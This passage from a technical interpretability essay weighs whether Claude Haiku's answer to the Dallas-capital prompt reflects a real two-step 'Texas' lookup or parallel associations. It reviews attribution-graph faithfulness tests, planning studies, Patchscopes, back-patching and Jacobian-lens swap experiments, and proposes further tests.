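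Jacopin's models are much smaller than Haiku, and the features came from a search for decoder vectors that promote rhyming words. This search favours features that produce the answer over features that represent a plan. But Jacopin also ran a test without a transcoder, replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents these results as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation of it.

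The experiment nevertheless suggests a check on the Dallas swap, which is to measure how much the "California" features raise the probability of "Sacramento" on prompts that have nothing to do with capitals. If the features promote the word directly, injecting them could change the answer without Haiku using the state to find its capital.

### Agreement across many features

The case studies test a few boxes the researchers chose. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and deleted the features in each graph one at a time, with a patch covering the feature's own layer and the next two. They measured how much the activity of each later feature changed, as a share of its original value, and compared this with the influence the graph assigned to the deleted feature over the later one. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are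 unrelated, was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

This is fairly good agreement, but part of it is automatic, because some of the later features are inside the patch range, where direct effects match the graph by construction. The comparison also ignores signs, because the influence formula uses absolute values. A pair could therefore count as agreement even if one feature suppresses the other in the graph but strengthens it in the experiment.

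In another test, they made the same change to 18L and to its local replacement model, and compared what happened in later layers. They changed an earlier feature, added a random direction, or added the direction to which a feature's encoder responds. One layer after the intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two effects *u* and *v* have the same length and a similarity of 0.8, then

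$$\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2} = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

This corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The reported figures are averages, so this is only a rough estimate for a typical case.

The discrepancies compounded significantly over later layers. The direction of the effects became gradually less accurate, and their size could be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation denominators. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLPs better, but their effects were slightly less faithful in direction and more inaccurate in size.

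PLTs were about as faithful as CLTs in direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but with the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. This test gives little reason to prefer one type over the other, even though the PLT clearly did better in the toy model of Lange and colleagues.

A chain from an early "Dallas" feature through "Texas" to a late "say Austin" feature probably spans many layers, over which errors of this kind build up. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures seem at odds with the success of their case studies, and suspect several reasons. Much of the mismatch probably arises because the case studies used coarse tests. The researchers changed groups of features, usually checked only whether other groups and outputs went up or down, and used the layer with the largest effect. They also think a single feature contributes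 only part of a step, so a group should capture more of the step than any one of its members. A prediction such as "Texas falls and other capitals rise" can therefore be right even if the predicted amounts are wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". That level of accuracy is enough to show that Haiku's answer depends on something connected with Texas, but may not be enough to distinguish a two-step chain from a pair of associations.

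### How associations could produce the same results

Suppose Haiku never uses the state to look up a capital. Its "Texas" features add 3 to the scores of Austin, Houston and Dallas, and its "capital" features add 3 to the scores of Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. The model answers with the city that has the highest total, which is Austin with 6. The "California" features, when active, add 3 to the scores of Sacramento, Los Angeles and Oakland. The table shows how this invented model responds to interventions like those on Haiku.

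| Intervention | Austin | Houston, Dallas | Sacramento | Atlanta | Los Angeles, Oakland | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Austin |
| "Texas" reversed | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Another state capital |
| "capital" reversed | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | A city that isn't a capital |
| "Texas" reversed, "California" added | 0 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Sacramento |

The invented model gives the same kinds of answers as Haiku. It could also explain why places outside the United States needed larger injections. If "capital" adds nothing to foreign capitals on this prompt, features that add 3 to Paris would only tie it with Sacramento and Atlanta, so putting Paris ahead would take a stronger injection.

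Ameisen and colleagues describe a somewhat similar case in 18L, using the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball. Inhibiting either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer but comparatively little effect on the other group. The researchers took this to confirm that the two paths run in parallel. The inhibition results for "Dallas" and "capital" show the same pattern, and they fit parallel contributions to "Austin" as well as a lookup.

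Adding "Texan" to "capital" gives Austin because it is the only city that fits both. If adding gave the right answer for every state, one could argue that this is simply how a network finds a capital, and the disagreement might be mostly about words. But a sum should fail in predictable cases. Suppose "Illinois" adds 5 to Chicago and only 1 to Springfield, and "capital" adds 3 to Springfield. Chicago would score 5 and Springfield 4, so a model with these associations that answered "Springfield" would have to be doing more than adding them.

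### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One such experiment would measure whether "Texas" and "capital" have a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Let $S_{TC}$ be the score of "Austin" with both groups active, $S_T$ and $S_C$ its score with only one of them active, and $S_0$ its score with neither. The interaction is

$$I = S_{TC} - S_T - S_C + S_0$$

In the invented model, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. If a later unit became active only when both groups were present, the scores might be 6, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction would be 4. A large interaction would be evidence that Haiku combines the state with the question rather than just adding two preferences.

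The test has to use the model's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. In the invented model with its seven cities, the probability of Austin is about 83% with both groups active, 31% with either one alone, and 14% with neither. Applying the same formula to these probabilities gives an interaction of about 0.35, even though the two groups' effects on the raw scores add exactly. A small interaction in the raw scores could also come from normalisation, so only a large one would be convincing.

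This experiment tests the second step, from Texas to Austin. To test the first step, from Dallas to Texas, researchers could select the "Texas" group of features using only the Dallas prompt, then test the same group on other Texan cities, such as El Paso and Lubbock. If Haiku has one intermediate result for all Texan cities, the same features should be active and the same swap should work. The group should work less well for the new cities if Haiku relies on separate associations for each city.

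Cities with misleading names would make this test harder to pass. Michigan City is in Indiana, whose capital is Indianapolis, but a tendency to associate the word "Michigan" with the state of Michigan would favour Lansing. A model could still answer correctly if it had learned to associate the whole name with Indiana. The earlier example about Ann, who left Dallas for Ohio, would help rule out this kind of association because the relevant state depends on the rest of the sentence.

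Researchers could also predict the effects of changing single features. Ameisen and colleagues say that an ideal graph would accurately predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. For the Dallas graph, researchers could write down beforehand which features in the "Texas" box respond to "Dallas", which promote "Austin", and by how much. Testing these predictions would show whether the chain exists only in the grouped diagram.

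A further experiment would inhibit "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their original activity. If Austin's score recovered, the effect of "Dallas" must have passed through "Texas". If it didn't, the effect would have come through the shortcut or some unlabelled route. Two associations that run through the "Texas" features would also produce a recovery, so the experiment can distinguish the chain only from the shortcut.

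### Conditions that could fail

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* offers a stricter standard for such experiments, although it studies planning, not recall. It sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans a word without writing the plan down. First, an internal representation of the word must cause the model to produce that word somewhere beyond the next token. Second, the representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which a model can fail to do even when it meets the first condition.

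The study illustrates the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin" later. This would count as planning under the second condition only if the representation also caused the model to output "is". It probably doesn't, since a model can easily predict "is" without representing the capital.

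The main experiments used open-weight Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected word is "accountant", so the model should write "an" next. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" when it was correct. The researchers selected planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last word of the prompt, and it had to either promote the planned word (or its beginning) or have that word in at least five of its ten strongest examples.

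The researchers set these features to zero when the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five when it had answered wrongly. Zeroing the features lowered accuracy on prompts that needed "an", and strengthening them raised it substantially. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", the more common word, which models may choose without a plan. As a control, the researchers changed random features. Zeroing these sometimes hurt performance, but strengthening them didn't improve it.

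The "accountant" features might simply have promoted "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again while freezing all other features. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features now did harm as often as it helped. So much of the original effect must have passed through other features, probably the ones that promote "a" or "an". This test gives much better evidence of a chain than a changed answer alone, because it checks whether the later step is necessary.

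The same approach gave a mostly negative result for rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, the researchers reversed the rhyme features at three times their original activity and injected the features for another rhyme at seven times their original activity. In the larger models, this produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, while ordinary rhyming was about 60% accurate. The first condition was therefore met in a fair share of cases.

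To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the rewritten line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original did. The study found some planning of short phrases in larger models, but little sign that they write a whole line to lead up to its rhyme. If the researchers had checked only whether the last word changed, the couplets would have looked like evidence of planning.

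The California swap corresponds to the first condition, because changing the representation of the state changed the answer. To correspond to the second, an experiment would have to show that the state affects later steps in ways that a preference for "Sacramento" can't explain. The earlier test, which asks for a state's largest city, could show this, but only together with the measurement of interaction.

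## Evidence on two-step recall that uses no learned features

The California swap pushed Haiku's activations in directions that a CLT had learned and people had labelled. Other researchers have studied similar two-step questions, which the model must answer immediately, but without using a transcoder. Some checked only the answers, while others read, moved or edited the model's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream. This work involves no transcoder error, pruning or feature labels, so its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as those in the Dallas diagram.

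Evidence that uses no learned features has its own assumptions. Testing a model's answers assumes that it couldn't have answered correctly without two-step recall. Reading its hidden states assumes that the information was already there and wasn't supplied by the method itself. The researchers also usually decided beforehand what the intermediate result should be, so they could easily miss a model that took a different route.

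### Questions without an easy shortcut

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate result is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could also give that answer because Johansson is American. A 2024 study used questions chosen to exclude cases where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training text. It measured how often models that knew both facts separately could combine them. The best models correctly answered about 80% of the questions with a country as the intermediate result, but only about 5% of those with a year.

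A filter like this would almost certainly remove the Dallas prompt, because Dallas and Austin appear together in a great deal of text.

Invented facts are a stricter control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Those successes are strong evidence of a real two-step process, because no training text could have linked the invented entity directly to the answer. The failures are harder to interpret, since models may store facts from fine-tuning differently from those learned in their original training.

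Newer models do better on ordinary facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions whose intermediate answers are mostly numbers. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. That number is 43, so the question is about 1943, a year with no obvious connection to technetium. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%.

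The Gemini figure is less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning. He counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without this appearing in the response. If the figure is roughly right, the poor 2024 results with years did not reflect a permanent limit on recall through numbers.

Models still have this difficulty. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off combined two facts from memory on only 37–64% of questions, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the models succeeded at least 94% of the time. They can evidently follow a chain of two facts, so the difficulty seems to be in recalling the second fact from a result they have just worked out.

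### Reading the intermediate result

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the intermediate result inside six open-weight models. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer after they deleted part of the first step, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

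They read hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. They copied the state at the word "Imagine" into a second prompt, which contained a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the list. If the continuation named John Lennon, they counted the intermediate result as readable. The table gives the share of questions where this worked and the average layer at which it first worked.

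| Model (layers) | Readable when the answer was right | Average layer | Readable when the answer was wrong | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

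In three of the six models, the intermediate result was readable about as often in failures as in successes. So even when an intermediate result is readable, the model may not use it to reach its answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same pattern in its review of earlier work, where models often retrieve the right intermediate result but their higher layers don't use it.

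These percentages could be too low, because a failed reading doesn't prove that the information is missing. They could also be too high, because the copied state passes through more layers of the same model in the second prompt, and those layers might compute "John Lennon" from a state that contained only "performer" and "Imagine".

In all six models, the intermediate result became readable at "Imagine" at an earlier average layer than the answer did at the last word of the prompt, which fits a two-step chain. To test whether information moved between the two positions, Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last word over seven layers at a time, and looked for the intermediate result at the last word in two ways. At least one of these methods found a sign of transfer in 71–97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. However, a changed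 answer after blocking shows only that some information at "Imagine" matters, not necessarily "John Lennon".

### Giving the model another chance

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes fails because it works out the intermediate result too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs next. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back at the same word in an earlier layer, and reran the model from there. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used, and it produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and which word they patched.

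Those figures are upper limits on what the method can repair, because a case counted as repaired if moving a state to an earlier layer worked even once, and a 40-layer model has 780 ways to make such a move. The successes still suggest that the model often contained the necessary knowledge but did not apply it at the right point.

The intermediate result appearing too late probably doesn't fully explain the failures. In the table, it appears later in failures for four of the models but slightly earlier for the other two. Greenblatt also found that adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Opus 4's two-step accuracy from 17% to 31%. The extra tokens give the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers for doing the steps in sequence.

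### Direct routes and overlapping steps

A model may answer some two-step questions without computing an intermediate result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) decoded hidden states during two-step recall and found two kinds of processing. Either the intermediate result appeared on the way to the answer, or the model answered with no detectable trace of one.

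The direct kind was dominant when the input and the answer had a simple geometric relationship in the model's embedding spaces, where tokens are represented as vectors. For example, if adding roughly the same vector takes every city to the capital of its state, a model could go from Dallas to Austin without representing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues make a compatible but more specific claim, that Haiku uses both a chain and a shortcut on the same prompt. The decoding method could also have missed intermediate results that the model did represent.

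Even where both results appear, they may not appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the idea that a model always finishes the first step before starting the second. It proposes that information about the final answer can become available at the last word through the surrounding context, and that the two kinds of recall can strengthen each other. This early information acts somewhat like an intuition, and it influences the output more in weaker models and on longer chains.

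There is a hint of this in Biran and colleagues' measurements. In three of their six models, the answer became readable at the last word in an earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate result did there. This doesn't refute their account, because the averages cover different sets of questions and the intermediate result was readable earlier still at "Imagine". But mutual strengthening would resemble the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features in the PLT graph for 18L.

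### Swapping an unspoken word

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the lens measures how a small change in the hidden state $h_\ell$ would change the final layer's state, averaged over word positions and a thousand prompts:

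$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final states into word scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The "spider" direction, for example, on average makes the model more likely to say "spider" at that position or a later one. Each direction's label comes from the formula, so nobody has to choose it.

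On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant" with the formula

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

where *V* contains the two words' directions, *c* gives the amount of each in the hidden state, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the state contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would now contain 0.5 and 3, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

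Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate result for a randomly chosen one of the same type produced the answer that fits the new result in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap might have worked only because the "ant" direction already contained some "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate result with swapping the answers directly, over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate result before computing the answer. The timing does not rule out two separate associations, since "ant" could make "6" more likely while "legs" makes all the usual leg counts of animals more likely.

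The same word can also lead to different answers depending on the question. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, each answer changed to China's. Across four types of concept, the target answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Country swaps were the most reliable and number-word swaps did poorly, similar to the gap between countries and years in the 2024 tests. But the models may hold numbers in a form that the lens directions don't match, so a failed swap doesn't show that the models lack an intermediate number.

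A further experiment helps explain how an intermediate result can be readable but have little effect. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states from prompts that imply the same intermediate result, which gave them a direction for it that did not depend on the lens. They then split this direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
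|---|---|
| The part made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The part made of lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Someone could therefore detect "China" in a hidden state mostly from a component that by itself has almost no effect on the answer.

Whether the model uses what the lens shows also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to continue the text or name a famous author who wrote in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

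Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced two-step accuracy to nearly zero at the strongest setting. Performance on a general-knowledge quiz also fell sharply, so the harm was not limited to tasks that need intermediate results.

The lens has weaknesses that matter for the Dallas question. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as a biased linear approximation that estimates which words the model may produce later. The lens could show "Texas" because Texas is a likely topic of the next few sentences, even if the model doesn't use it to find the capital, so the swaps are better evidence than the readings. The lens also covers only single tokens, as Barez and colleagues point out, so it has no direction for a state like New Mexico. Its readings are mostly noise in the first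 third of the layers, whereas Patchscopes found intermediate results there in Llama and Pythia. The models may differ, or the second prompt in Patchscopes may have given the model a chance to complete the first step.

### How far the agreement supports the Dallas diagram

These studies make a Texas step in Haiku more plausible. Patchscopes and the Jacobian lens both revealed intermediate results without a sparsity penalty, a limited dictionary of features or hand-drawn boxes, so none of these can explain the agreement. Attention could respond to the lens swaps, but not to the interventions on the Dallas prompt. Gurnee is also an author of the study that contains the Dallas diagram, so the two lines of work are not entirely separate.

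These studies support the existence of such a step, but they don't show how much it contributes. The lens experiments used later Claude models than the one in the diagram, and success on questions without shortcuts shows only that a model can do two-step recall when it has no shortcut. The Dallas prompt allows a shortcut through the direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the chain might account for most of the answer or very little of it. The studies also don't check which features belong in the "Texas" box, whether "say a capital" is a separate step, or whether any arrow has the right strength.

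A closer comparison would apply both methods to one model. Neuronpedia hosts both attribution graphs and Jacobian lens readings for open-weight models, so researchers could generate a graph for the Dallas prompt, record how much of Austin's score it attributes to the "Texas" box, and then remove the lens direction for "Texas" at the same layers. If Austin's score fell by much less than the graph predicted, the graph would probably overstate the role of the Texas step, unless the model also represents Texas in directions that the lens misses.
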